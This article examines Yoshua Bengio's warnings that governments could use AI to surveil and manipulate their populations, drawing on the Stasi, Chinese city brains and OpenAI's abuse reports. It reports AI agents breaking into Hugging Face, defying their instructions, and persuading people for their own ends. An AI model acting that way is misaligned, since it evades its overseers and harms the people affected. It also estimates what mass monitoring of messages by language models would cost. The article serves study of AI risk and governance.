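# Yoshua Bengio's warning that authoritarian governments could use AI to control and manipulate populations, and the regulation proposed in response

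## Authoritarian rule and the terms of the argument

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has warned since 2019 that governments could use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch, persuade and coerce their own people in order to keep or extend their power. Bengio helped develop deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and underlies nearly all current AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He founded the Montreal research institute Mila and the non-profit laboratory LawZero, and he chairs the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks that about thirty governments support.

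Governments and researchers have proposed rules against this danger that include bans on particular uses of AI, export controls on computer chips, and international treaties. Both the warning and the rules rest on an account of how authoritarian governments hold power and why this has taken so many resources, since AI would change little if watching and coercing a population had always taken few.

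### Who lives under authoritarian rule

Under an authoritarian government, people cannot remove their rulers through free elections, and the courts, press and legislature do not effectively check those rulers' power. Many such governments hold elections. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which rates countries with the help of more than 4,200 experts, therefore distinguishes two kinds of autocracy, its term for roughly the same thing. In a closed autocracy, such as China or Saudi Arabia, no multiparty election decides who governs. In an electoral autocracy, such as Russia or Turkey, parties compete for office, but speech and association are too restricted, or the voting too flawed, for the contest to be fair.

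The institute's latest annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 6 billion people, 74 per cent of the world's population, lived in autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005. About 3.8 billion of them lived in electoral autocracies and 2.3 billion in closed ones.

The number of autocracies is slightly uncertain, because 21 countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number could be anywhere from 84 to 105. The number of people living in them depends heavily on how India is classified. V-Dem classes India as an electoral autocracy, and the research site Our World in Data puts its population at 1.4 billion. If India is counted as a democracy instead, the total is about 4.6 billion, which is still more than half of humanity.

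### How such governments stay in power

A government that silences the press and makes elections meaningless also loses the ordinary ways of learning who opposes it. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, the economists Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) start from the premise that autocracies repress in different ways, but all need precise information about opposition within the population and run large surveillance systems to get it.

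They also try to control what the population can learn. Government censorship of the media was the most common tactic among the 44 countries that V-Dem found moving towards autocracy in 2025, and 32 of them used it. Censorship takes labour, because somebody has to read the newspapers and listen to the broadcasts, and it is less effective where people can receive news from abroad. Much of its effect comes from journalists who censor themselves because they fear punishment.

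Opponents who speak up anyway face dismissal, arrest, torture or worse. These punishments are hard to target. Police who cannot tell an organiser from a grumbler must either leave both alone or punish both, and punishing grumblers makes new opponents. Governments offer the rest of the population inducements, including subsidised food and housing, secure jobs, and privileges for the people whose support matters most. They must pay for these every year, whether or not the economy can support the expense.

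Authoritarian rulers need officials to carry out orders, police to make arrests and, in a crisis, soldiers who are willing to fire. Any of these people may refuse, leak information, stall or change sides, so rulers have to spend money and attention on keeping them loyal. On some accounts, AI might one day remove this dependence on other people.

### What it cost East Germany

The best-documented case is the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany. When the regime fell in the winter of 1989–90, citizens occupied the Stasi's offices and stopped its staff from destroying the files. According to Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, the Stasi had 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial informers in 1989, in a population of 16.4 million. It had one employee for every 180 citizens, whereas the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. Including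 informers, about one in 59 East Germans worked for the Stasi.

The staff figure of 91,015 is secure. It comes from the BStU, the federal agency that took charge of the files after reunification. Historians still disagree about the number of informers. The total of 189,000 comes from the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, whose study raised an earlier estimate of 174,000, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued in 2013 that a total of this size was far too high, because recruiters under pressure exaggerated their results and some people appeared in several categories at once. Spiekermann (2014), in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, describes the dispute and notes that an internal report for the minister, Erich Mielke, listed 109,281 informers in 1988, which is still one for every 150 inhabitants. Kowalczuk's critics replied that the total would be much higher if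 it included everyone who passed information to party organisations and state offices, and not only to the Stasi.

Running a network of informers took an enormous amount of work, and the network still missed a good deal. In a chapter of the volume that Spiekermann edited, the historian Gary Bruce describes Perleberg, a quiet rural district of about 90,000 people, where eighteen operational officers ran some 600 informers. In 1987 the officers held 2,787 meetings with them, about three a week for each officer, and the informers produced more than 5,000 written reports. The officers also had to find, vet and cultivate every recruit. Their superiors judged them by the number of informers and meetings, so they recruited whoever was easiest to get. These were often party members, whose neighbours knew to be careful around them, and sometimes people the officers had blackmailed, who made poor spies.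 In the regime's last years, at least 40 per cent of the district's monitoring operations began with opened mail or with tips from unregistered contacts such as headteachers and factory managers.

A shortage of labour also limited how the Stasi could use its information. In the 1970s and 1980s it moved away from open violence towards *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), covert campaigns to ruin a person's reputation, career and friendships. Each campaign took planning and staff time, and Spiekermann cites an estimate that they directly affected between 1,000 and 10,000 people over the life of the state. Most East Germans obeyed without being targeted. Jedlitschka argues that the crucial element of power was the myth that the service was everywhere. People behaved as though someone might be listening, so the Stasi did not have to listen to all of them.

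The state never relied on fear alone. Under Erich Honecker, who led the ruling party from 1971, it tried to win approval with social benefits and measures that favoured workers while it continued to expand the security apparatus. Jens Gieseke, a historian of the Stasi who also writes in Spiekermann's volume, judges that the economic, social and security policies all failed. The policies interfered with one another. For example, the Stasi acted against engineers and managers who had private contacts in the West, which held back technical progress that might have paid for the benefits. The party also could not keep out Western radio and television, which gave most people a rival account of events.

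Some of the damage to East German society could be measured only after the rulers responsible had lost power. Lichter and colleagues compared counties on either side of the GDR's internal district borders, where the density of informers differed partly because each district office chose its own methods. After reunification, people from more heavily watched counties trusted strangers less, and a one-standard-deviation increase in informer density was associated with 84 euros less monthly income and 1.4 percentage points more time in unemployment. The comparison assumes that counties across a border were otherwise alike, but the result held when the economists controlled for prewar differences in industry, religion and voting.

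In 1989, when hundreds of thousands of East Germans took to the streets, the Stasi gave up almost without resistance. The country's rulers had taken great care over its loyalty: between 1968 and 1982, 47 per cent of Stasi personnel had a relative in the service. But as the economy decayed and the party refused reform, even committed officers grew estranged from the leadership. Spiekermann concludes that an intelligence service can prolong a regime's life but cannot stop the erosion of trust in its leaders. East Germany is an extreme case, a frontier state beside a richer country that spoke the same language, and its leaders spent more on security than their allies did. Other authoritarian governments have managed with fewer spies, but they have all had to find people to do the watching and keep them loyal.

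### Control, propaganda and manipulation

Population control here means steering what a population does and says through monitoring, reward and punishment, not managing birth rates. The monitoring part is surveillance, the systematic collection and analysis of information about people in order to influence or manage them. The term is neutral, since a health ministry that tracks an epidemic is also conducting surveillance. The Stasi often had difficulty with the analysis, because 5,000 reports a year from one rural district are of little use until somebody has read them.

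Propaganda is communication that a state or party organises to shape public belief in its own interest. It can be entirely true, because the term depends on who organises the communication and why. Persuasion is broader, and means changing someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication, whether honest or not. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, for example by exploiting panic so that they act before they think. These categories overlap and can be hard to tell apart.

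Suppose a state broadcaster accurately reports that the government has opened forty new hospitals but omits that half of them have no doctors. This is propaganda, and if it improves viewers' opinion of the government, it is also successful persuasion. Whether it is manipulation depends largely on what else viewers can see. If another channel reports the lack of doctors, the broadcast resembles a lawyer's closing speech, one-sided in a way that everyone can allow for. If the government has shut that channel down, the omission leaves viewers with a false belief they cannot correct, and it is fair to call that deception even though every sentence was true.

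Suppose a finance ministry runs a chatbot that discusses a new tax with citizens, giving correct figures and sound arguments but hiding who runs it. Users can judge the arguments for themselves, but the concealment bypasses their judgement, because they would check or discount the figures if they knew the source. This is manipulation to the extent that hiding the source is what makes the arguments convincing. A user who would have been convinced anyway has been persuaded in the ordinary way, though deceived about the source. To distinguish manipulation from persuasion, an experiment would have to tell some participants who runs the chatbot, as well as measure how far opinions moved.

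### Misuse, private power and loss of control

People often confuse three dangers in public discussion of AI and power. A government could misuse AI that obeys it, or private owners of AI could gain so much power that nobody else can check them. The best-known danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, distinguishes misuse from loss of control by whose aims conflict. In deliberate misuse, the system does what its operator wants but the operator's aims conflict with society's, whereas in loss of control the system's behaviour conflicts with the aims of both.

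Losing control of AI and governments misusing it call for different remedies. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably reduces the chance of losing control of them, but it doesn't protect people whose government gives those systems harmful instructions. It may even leave them worse off, because the government then has a more reliable tool.

Private power could become extremely concentrated without a dictator or a disobedient machine, as the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours argues at length in *Extreme power concentration*. Large undertakings have always needed many people (130,000 on the Manhattan Project at its peak, 1.5 million at Amazon today), and their leaders have had to persuade those people that the work is at least acceptable. An owner of sufficiently capable AI could do without most of them. This is a forecast, and 80,000 Hours concedes that competition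 between developers might instead keep good systems in many hands. The argument applies to governments as well as companies, and private power and state misuse overlap, because a company may sell its systems to an authoritarian government or grow strong enough to dictate to an elected one. A measure against one danger can also worsen another. Bengio grants that if the law allows only a few licensed laboratories to work on the most dangerous systems, the people who control those laboratories may end up with too much power.

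Elected governments can use all of these tools too. The historian Josef Foschepoth estimates that Western agencies confiscated at least 109 million items of post in democratic West Germany between 1955 and 1972, with no parliamentary commission supervising the agencies. Unlike in an authoritarian state, courts, journalists and voters in a democracy can stop such a practice once they learn of it, but in this case that took a long time, and Foschepoth's book came out in 2012.

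Elected governments do not always stay democratic. Our World in Data lists India, Turkey and Venezuela among the countries whose people have lost democratic rights, and all three had elected governments when the loss began. V-Dem's 44 countries in decline include Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. All three still count as democracies, but in 2025 the United States fell out of V-Dem's highest category, liberal democracy, for the first time in more than fifty years, mainly because checks on the president had weakened. Its elections had so far held up. If a legislature approves a camera network or a database of citizens' movements under one government, the next government will inherit it, even if the courts can no longer restrain that government.

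## What Bengio has said about governments misusing AI

Bengio worried about governments misusing AI before he worried about AI escaping human control. In 2019 he warned of surveillance and political control, but thought that losing control of AI was too distant to need attention. He changed his mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and loss of control became his main subject. In 2026 he said that a dictatorship built with AI was more likely than loss of control. Over those seven years, his warnings also came to cover a wider range of governments and to assume that their AI would be far more capable.

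### China and face recognition, 2019

In an interview with the journalist Jeremy Kahn for Bloomberg in early 2019, Bengio said he was concerned that the technology he had helped create would be used to control people's behaviour and influence their minds. "This is the 1984 Big Brother scenario," he said, referring to George Orwell's novel about a state that watches its citizens through screens in their homes. "I think it's becoming more and more scary." Other newspapers, including the Macau Daily Times, reprinted Kahn's article as *Deep learning ‘godfather’ Bengio worries about China’s use of AI* (2019).

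In the text the Macau Daily Times printed, the details about China come from Kahn, who wrote that the government had begun to use cameras and face recognition to monitor public behaviour from jaywalking to political dissent. He added that it used a national credit platform to blacklist rail and air passengers for "anti-social" conduct. Bengio passed judgement on these practices and made a fairly narrow demand: "The use of your face to track you should be highly regulated." He also said that technology with nothing to counter it "just leads to more concentration of power and wealth", but he was talking there about job losses and the redistribution of wealth.

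In April 2019 the journal *Nature* published another interview, which Bengio had given in January. In it he spoke about authoritarian governments in general, saying that AI could help "those in power to keep that power, and to increase it". He was most concerned about what was "not happening in broad daylight" but in military laboratories, security organisations and "private companies providing services to governments or the police". Although China was his main example in 2019, he also objected to an American company's sales to the police. Common Dreams, reporting the interview in *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'*, added that in the same week he had joined more than two dozen other researchers in asking Amazon to stop selling its face-recognition software, Rekognition, to police departments.

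### Essays of 2023 and 2024

In his September 2023 essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio wrote that governments could use AI "to strengthen their hold on power", and gave "cameras and online discourse monitoring" and "AI-driven policing and military weapons" as examples. This is one sentence in a long essay mainly about rogue AI, his term for powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended the harm. His list of deliberate misuses includes market manipulation, fraud, election interference, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but no example of a government acting against its own citizens. He discusses authoritarian governments partly because he expects them to make bad decisions about dangerous systems, which would make a rogue AI more likely.

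Even Bengio's passage on mass persuasion is about rogue AI. He imagines armies of AI "trolls" on social media that study their targets and then persuade them to change their political opinions or take some action. He presents this as an attack humanity might have to repel, although a government could do the same with AI that obeyed it.

Bengio wrote that if one democratic country controlled the most advanced AI and its democracy then collapsed, all of humanity could be in danger. He also warned that governments that funded AI research might try to exploit the results against their "internal political opponents". By 2023, then, he no longer assumed that the threat would come from a foreign or already authoritarian government.

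In a July 2024 post on his blog, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio discussed two kinds of AI that did not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match human experts at nearly all mental tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. He argued that even if somebody discovered how to control a superintelligence, the world would still lack institutions to stop people from abusing its power. He feared corporations using AGI to co-opt their governments, nations using it to dominate other nations, and "governments using it to oppress their people".

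The post replies to a series of objections, and it discusses autocracy most fully in the reply to people who think the West must race to stay ahead of China. Bengio shares some of their concern because he thinks democratic institutions protect human rights much better than autocratic ones. Autocratic governments, he wrote, already use AI and social media "to solidify their internal propaganda and control dissent", including through internet monitoring and facial recognition. He cited no specific case or source for this. More advanced AI, he wrote, could "help autocrats stay in power and increase their dominance" and perhaps even bring about an autocratic world government. Later in the same paragraph, he argued that nobody's preferred political system would matter if an uncontrolled superintelligence defeated humanity.

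Bengio discussed the political dangers at greater length in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, an October 2024 essay for the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation. He sorted the threats from AGI and superintelligence into four classes: adversaries who use AI for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, damage to democratic processes, damage to the rule of law, and loss of control to rogue AI. He insisted that governments must deal with all four together. He thought a race to reach AGI before an adversary, in particular, could greatly increase the dangers to democracy at home.

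Bengio discussed personalised persuasion as a threat to democratic processes. He cited an experiment from EPFL, a Swiss university, in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 tried to change people's opinions in a written conversation. He reported that GPT-4 was much more persuasive than a human when it had access to the person's Facebook page, but the experimenters actually gave it a short demographic profile of each person, including age, gender and political leaning. Bengio argued that additional training would make such a system even more persuasive, and that an ill-intentioned user could probably start from a model that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. He feared that if AI also became good at planning, it could badly destabilise democracies and help totalitarian regimes to rise.

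In discussing the rule of law, Bengio wrote that modern democracy grew up with communication technologies such as the post and the newspaper, at a time when "no single human could easily defeat a majority of other humans" if the majority could communicate and coordinate. He argued that whoever controlled the first superintelligence might be able to defeat a majority through cyberattacks, political influence or military force. Some people would be tempted to try, and might justify it by saying their opponents would otherwise do it first. He wanted to prevent outcomes such as a self-coup, in which a leader who came to office legally seizes powers that the law does not grant.

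East Germany also had a postal service and newspapers, but the Stasi opened letters and the party controlled the press. Much depends on Bengio's condition that the majority can communicate and coordinate. Authoritarian governments try to prevent this, and AI that made them better at it could upset the balance long before anyone built a superintelligence.

### The warnings of 2026

By January 2026 Bengio had become much more optimistic about the technical side of AI safety. At LawZero he was developing Scientist AI, a system that learns to estimate what is true and has no goals of its own. But he told *Fortune* that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands for political reasons" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks*). LawZero had just appointed a board whose job included helping to prevent the laboratory's work from becoming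 "a tool of domination".

Bengio made his strongest statement in a long interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 16 April. He said the other catastrophic possibility, besides loss of control, was "humans using AI to construct an eventually worldwide dictatorship", and he later called AI dictatorship "the next biggest risk". A small group that controlled very capable AI could shape public opinion, "detect and kill off their opponents", and develop weapons to destroy countries that disagreed with it. He thought such a dictatorship would be much harder to remove than fascism or the Soviet Union, whose rulers had no comparable technology for surveillance and persuasion.

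He called this outcome "probably even more likely" than loss of control. When Wiblin expressed surprise, Bengio said he could now see a way to avoid losing control unintentionally. He had lowered his estimate of that danger, and he cited no new evidence that the danger of dictatorship had grown. His comparison therefore depends heavily on Scientist AI. In April he had not yet published the mathematics behind it, and he acknowledged that a full-scale version would cost billions that LawZero did not have. If the design fails or frontier AI companies ignore it, his reason for ranking dictatorship first no longer holds. He also declined to give a probability of catastrophe, because he knew of no scientific data from which to calculate one.

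In the same interview, he applied the warning to every government, including those on his own side. He wanted a group of countries, beginning with democracies, to share control over the most advanced AI because "a single government can be corrupted by power". Wiblin objected that ten or twenty governments might join together to oppress everyone else, and that a company at least has no army. Bengio replied that the countries would need a clear agreement about their mission and commitments, but did not say that such an arrangement was certain to work.

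On 14 June the Italian public broadcaster Rai showed another interview, *AI: Evolution Out of Control?* (2026). Bengio said that governments using AI to dominate society and undermine democracy was a less extreme danger than loss of control, but much more likely. He asked viewers to imagine Hitler or Stalin using the AI of 2026, and then the AI of two or three years later, to design weapons and monitor every citizen. He also argued that solving the problem of control would make AI more useful to people who want to control others. In a summary accompanying the transcript of another cut of the broadcast, *Yoshua Bengio: "AI Can Destroy Democracy"* (2026), he urges Europe to invest massively in AI and data centres, because regulation alone could not protect it from domination by other countries.

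In September Bengio returned to emphasizing AI that acts on its own. OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that can act without step-by-step instructions, had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July. Bengio told the news agency AFP that such autonomous action was the central threat, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He also said that AI might form a personal connection with people and "persuade humans to act in ways that suit it", with serious consequences for democracy. He was describing an AI pursuing its own ends, as the imagined trolls of 2023 were, rather than state propaganda.

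A week later, on 23 September, Bengio addressed the United Nations Security Council. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* names three global threats without ranking them: catastrophic misuse (for example by terrorists), power concentration and loss of control. Most of the speech concerned AI agents that had defied their instructions and the companies that built them. He objected that "a small group in a handful of countries" was making decisions that affect everyone, but he accused no government of misusing AI and did not mention surveillance or propaganda. He was asking the Council's permanent members to cooperate, including the United States and two countries that V-Dem classifies as autocracies, China and Russia. On 24 November, CBS News quoted him in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), which could refer to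 any of the three threats.

### How much evidence he offers

Bengio offers little evidence about how governments use AI. In 2019 the facts about China came from his interviewer, and in 2024 he wrote one unsourced sentence about autocratic governments. In April 2026 he referred to studies of AI persuasion without naming them. The one experiment he describes in any detail measured changes of opinion in a short conversation and involved no government. He can speak with authority about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, but how dictatorships survive is a question for historians and political scientists. Among those, he mainly cites Yuval Noah Harari, who now sits on LawZero's board.

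The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, has no chapter on state surveillance or on governments that turn AI against their own citizens. In July 2024 he recommended the report's first version for its coverage of threats to privacy and democracy and of the concentration of economic and political power. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task, so it mostly leaves out the specialised face-recognition systems that alarmed him in 2019. Its chapter on influence and manipulation reports that in experiments AI-generated text can change people's beliefs as effectively as text by human writers, and that people already use AI for manipulation in the real world, though not yet widely.

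### The argument in five premises

Bengio makes his points about governments in different places and for different purposes. Put in order, they form an argument with five premises:

1. AI makes surveillance cheap enough for a government to watch its whole population.
2. AI makes persuasion effective at scale, so that whoever controls it can shape what large numbers of people believe.
3. AI reduces rulers' need for human cooperation, because machines can do work for which rulers now depend on officials, police and soldiers.
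4. Some rulers will use AI in these ways.
5. Existing checks, inside the country and outside it, will not stop them.

If all five are true, authoritarian governments will become harder to remove, and some elected leaders will be able to make themselves just as hard to remove.

Bengio has held since 2019 that authoritarian governments could use AI for surveillance. He says little about cost, although the main difference AI would make is to make surveillance cheaper. The Soviet Union and East Germany watched their people without AI, but they needed large staffs to do it.

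The premise about persuasion combines several claims. In the Aspen essay, Bengio feared that persuasion would help totalitarian regimes arise where people still vote. In the podcast, he was thinking of rulers who already control the AI and use it to shape opinion, and in the Rai interview, of countries that influence the public abroad. These are different tasks. A party trying to win an election has to compete with other voices, whereas a dictatorship can silence most of them and may need only to keep people resigned or confused. An experiment could show that AI is good at one of these tasks without showing whether it is good at the others.

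Bengio is least explicit about a leader's need for human cooperation. He comes closest to discussing it in his 2023 reference to AI-driven policing and weapons and his 2024 remark about one person defeating a majority. He does not make the argument, found in the 80,000 Hours article on extreme power concentration, that a leader who can replace helpers with AI no longer needs their agreement.

The easiest premise to accept is that some rulers will use AI in these ways, at least for surveillance, since Bengio says autocratic governments already do. The premise about checks depends on the kind of government. Under an authoritarian government, the only remaining checks are foreign governments, the companies that supply the technology, and the people who might refuse or revolt. Democracies still have domestic checks, but whether those would hold is an open question. Bengio doubts they would. He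 told Wiblin that he did not think current democratic institutions were "robust enough to deal with those changes", and in 2024 he pointed out that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, while AGI might arrive sooner.

Bengio's argument would have some force even if AI propaganda convinced nobody and dictators still needed human soldiers, because cheap surveillance alone could help an existing dictatorship last longer. The worldwide dictatorship he described in April 2026 would require much more. Foreign armies brought down the fascist governments of Germany and Italy, while the Soviet Union broke up from within. To avoid both fates, a regime would have to suppress opposition at home and stay so far ahead in AI that no other country could threaten it.

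## Surveillance: can AI make it cheap to watch a whole population?

Bengio's first premise is about the cost of surveillance. Surveillance involves a series of separate tasks, and AI has changed their costs very unevenly. A government has to collect data, identify the people in it, link records about the same person, read what people write and say, pick out those who deserve attention, and then act on what it finds. If it cannot afford to act, it may know a great deal about its people and still not control them.

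### From the camera to the knock on the door

Collecting data costs nearly as much with AI as without it, because someone still has to buy, install and connect the cameras and store the footage. Phones, electronic payments and messaging apps made collection much cheaper, since a government that can give orders to a few large companies can get their records at little expense. AI mainly gives governments a reason to collect more, because it can review footage that nobody has time to watch and that would otherwise hardly be worth keeping. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a management system in Shanghai's Pudong district that, according to press reports in 2021, drew on at least 290,000 cameras.

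Working out who appears in the footage was impossible on this scale before the advances in computer vision of the 2010s. Software first finds a face in the image and rotates and scales it to a standard position. A neural network then converts the face into a vector, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on many photographs of a very large number of people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce nearly the same list and pictures of different people produce different ones. To identify a stranger, a computer compares the new vector with the stored vectors of known people, taken for example from identity-card photographs. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

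similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

A value near 1 means the network rates the two faces as very similar. The operator chooses a threshold, and the computer reports a match whenever the similarity exceeds it. Lawyers call the method remote biometric identification when it identifies people at a distance, from a face, gait or voice, without their participation.

The same software makes many more mistakes when it searches a larger database. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. That error rate hardly matters at a passport gate, where the computer compares a traveller with one stored photograph. In a search through 100 million photographs, it would produce about 100 wrong names for every face. Police can reduce the number by raising the threshold for a match, searching only among people whose phones were nearby, or having an officer check the candidates.

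A name is of little use until someone links it to a phone number, a train ticket or a police file. Much of the difficulty is bureaucratic, because departments keep separate databases in different formats and do not always want to share them. Ryan and colleagues found in Chinese state media and procurement documents that officials consider this work far from finished. Officials hope to solve the problem with "city brains" such as Pudong's, which tracks 150 "vital signs" of the district, from emergency calls to breaches of the rubbish rules, and is supported by smaller platforms for towns and villages. In 2023 one of those towns, Zhangjiang, ordered software that would "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms" and could pass the alarms up to the district, but the order did not specify what kind of gathering would count.

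AI has cut the cost of reading messages more than any other cost of surveillance. Older software could search messages for forbidden words, but people got around it with puns and code words. A language model can follow a conversation, recognise sarcasm and summarise what someone has written over a year. It does this well only in languages for which developers had plenty of text and a reason to use it. According to Ryan and colleagues, commercial models, including those of China's DeepSeek, are too weak in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages to monitor them effectively. The Chinese state is therefore paying for models in those languages, with the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling communication in them.

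Once the data are in order, a computer can score everyone and flag those above a threshold at almost no cost, but people still have to act on the flags. In 2020 a Chinese police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had matched a man on the street with a known fugitive and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. The arrest required officers who were close by and had nothing more urgent to do. Even a correct flag can go unused. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field study of a tax department whose AI system identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for following up and often acted late or inconsistently.

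A computer can impose some penalties without an officer, such as refusing to sell a train ticket, closing an account or issuing a fine. In its order, Zhangjiang planned for automatic enforcement against illegal parking and street vendors. AI therefore lowers the cost of excluding people from services much more than the cost of arresting them.

### What it would cost to read everything

A government that used a small language model to read 10,000 words a day from each of 1.4 billion people, roughly the population of China, would pay about $660 million a year at a 2025 list price, or 47 cents per person. For most people, 10,000 words would cover everything they type and a good part of what they say aloud. Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long, so 10,000 words is about 13,000 tokens, and the whole population would produce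 some 18 trillion tokens a day. Google's 2025 list price for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its small models, was 10 cents per million tokens of input, which comes to about $1.8 million a day.

A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, the daily output of twelve people. If readers worked 250 days a year, the government would need about 170 million people, more than a fifth of China's workforce, to read the whole population's output. At an assumed wage of $10,000 a year, they would cost $1.7 trillion a year, roughly 2,500 times as much as the model.

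The comparison holds even if these assumptions are far off. A model ten times as expensive would cost $6.6 billion a year, still a tiny fraction of the readers' wages. A security service is unlikely to send its citizens' messages to Google, but it could run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, on its own computers. It would then pay for chips and electricity instead of tokens. It could also save money by first using a simpler program to filter out messages such as shopping lists and weather reports.

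The $660 million covers only the reading. Messages on a Chinese platform are already stored on a company's servers, but recording ordinary speech requires microphones near everybody and software to transcribe the recordings. The sum also excludes whatever happens after the model has read the text. Flagging one person in a thousand each day would send officials 1.4 million reports daily. Another model could summarise and rank these reports, but somebody would eventually have to decide what to do.

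### How far governments have gone

In a 2019 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, the political scientist Steven Feldstein counted at least 75 countries, many of them democracies, that used AI for surveillance. Other researchers have since used his bibliography of 1,300 items. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses it to trace exports by Chinese firms. The count is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the use of large language models for monitoring and treats a country that had bought one system the same as a country with cameras on every corner.

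*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had demonstrated alone in 2019. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2023 that mass face recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy. In Iran, after the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the government installed street cameras with AI to detect women who broke the Islamic dress code, but many women continued to break it.

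China has gone furthest, but it does not give every citizen a social credit score computed by AI, although many people abroad believe it does. "Social credit" is a loose name for a collection of programmes that the central government set out to coordinate in 2014. Much of it records whether companies pay their taxes and meet safety rules. For individuals, the most powerful part is a set of blacklists, above all the courts' list of people who have failed to obey a judgment, often an order to repay a debt. People on that list cannot buy air tickets or seats on high-speed trains. These restrictions are harsh, but the list can be run from an ordinary database without AI.

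Some Chinese cities did experiment with scoring residents. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, residents started with 1,000 points, and officials added points for things like voluntary work and deducted them for offences. These schemes were local and had limited effects. Foreign reports often confused them with Sesame Credit, a commercial score from the payments company Ant that customers could use to avoid paying deposits. The confusion matters because there is no national score, and a critic who discovers this may conclude that the rest of the surveillance is a myth too.

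Language models are the newest surveillance tool, and some of the evidence about their use comes from OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned. In February 2025 OpenAI identified an operation linked to China whose members claimed to supply Chinese security services with live reports on protests in the West. They used OpenAI's models to debug code and write sales material, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of the movements of people classed as high-risk, a category the proposal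 did not define. Other accounts asked for help designing social media monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026).

The two users in the 2025 report asked ChatGPT for documents but did not use it for the monitoring itself, and OpenAI could not establish whether any agency had adopted their tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case closer to actual use. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT polish status reports on covert online operations against critics at home and abroad. According to these reports, teams in the user's province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and the operations used AI systematically for monitoring and for profiling targets, with 300 human operators in that one province. OpenAI could not confirm that the models were used, but it found online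 activity that closely matched some of the user's other claims.

OpenAI can observe only the people who use its products, so it can't see what an agency does with an open-weight model on the agency's own servers. OpenAI's reports are therefore good evidence of what some officials and contractors want, but they don't reliably indicate how much monitoring those people do.

Chinese officials' own announcements fill part of the gap. Ryan and colleagues found that Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1 to its city brain in February 2025 and that many local police bureaus announced similar steps that year. The police of Weiyuan County, in the western province of Gansu, wrote that their system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles. These announcements don't prove that the systems work, and local bureaus have reasons to look modern. Ryan and colleagues judge that city brains are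 still at an early stage in their use of generative AI, which produces text and images.

Researchers also disagree about how much people still have to do. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), a paper whose authors include Philip Torr and Robert Trager of Oxford, lists "no human in the loop" among the features shared by face-recognition networks, automatic censorship and predictive policing. This overstates how automated Chinese censorship is. AI does much of the work and can delete forbidden material within seconds, but Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still wanted people for their cultural and political judgement, though they expect better technology to reduce that need.

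### Whether face recognition reduces unrest

The best statistical test of whether this equipment helps the governments that buy it is *AI-tocracy*, which uses data on 344 Chinese prefectures, a type of administrative area. Beraja and colleagues took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies had bought from face-recognition firms. In one of these, from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

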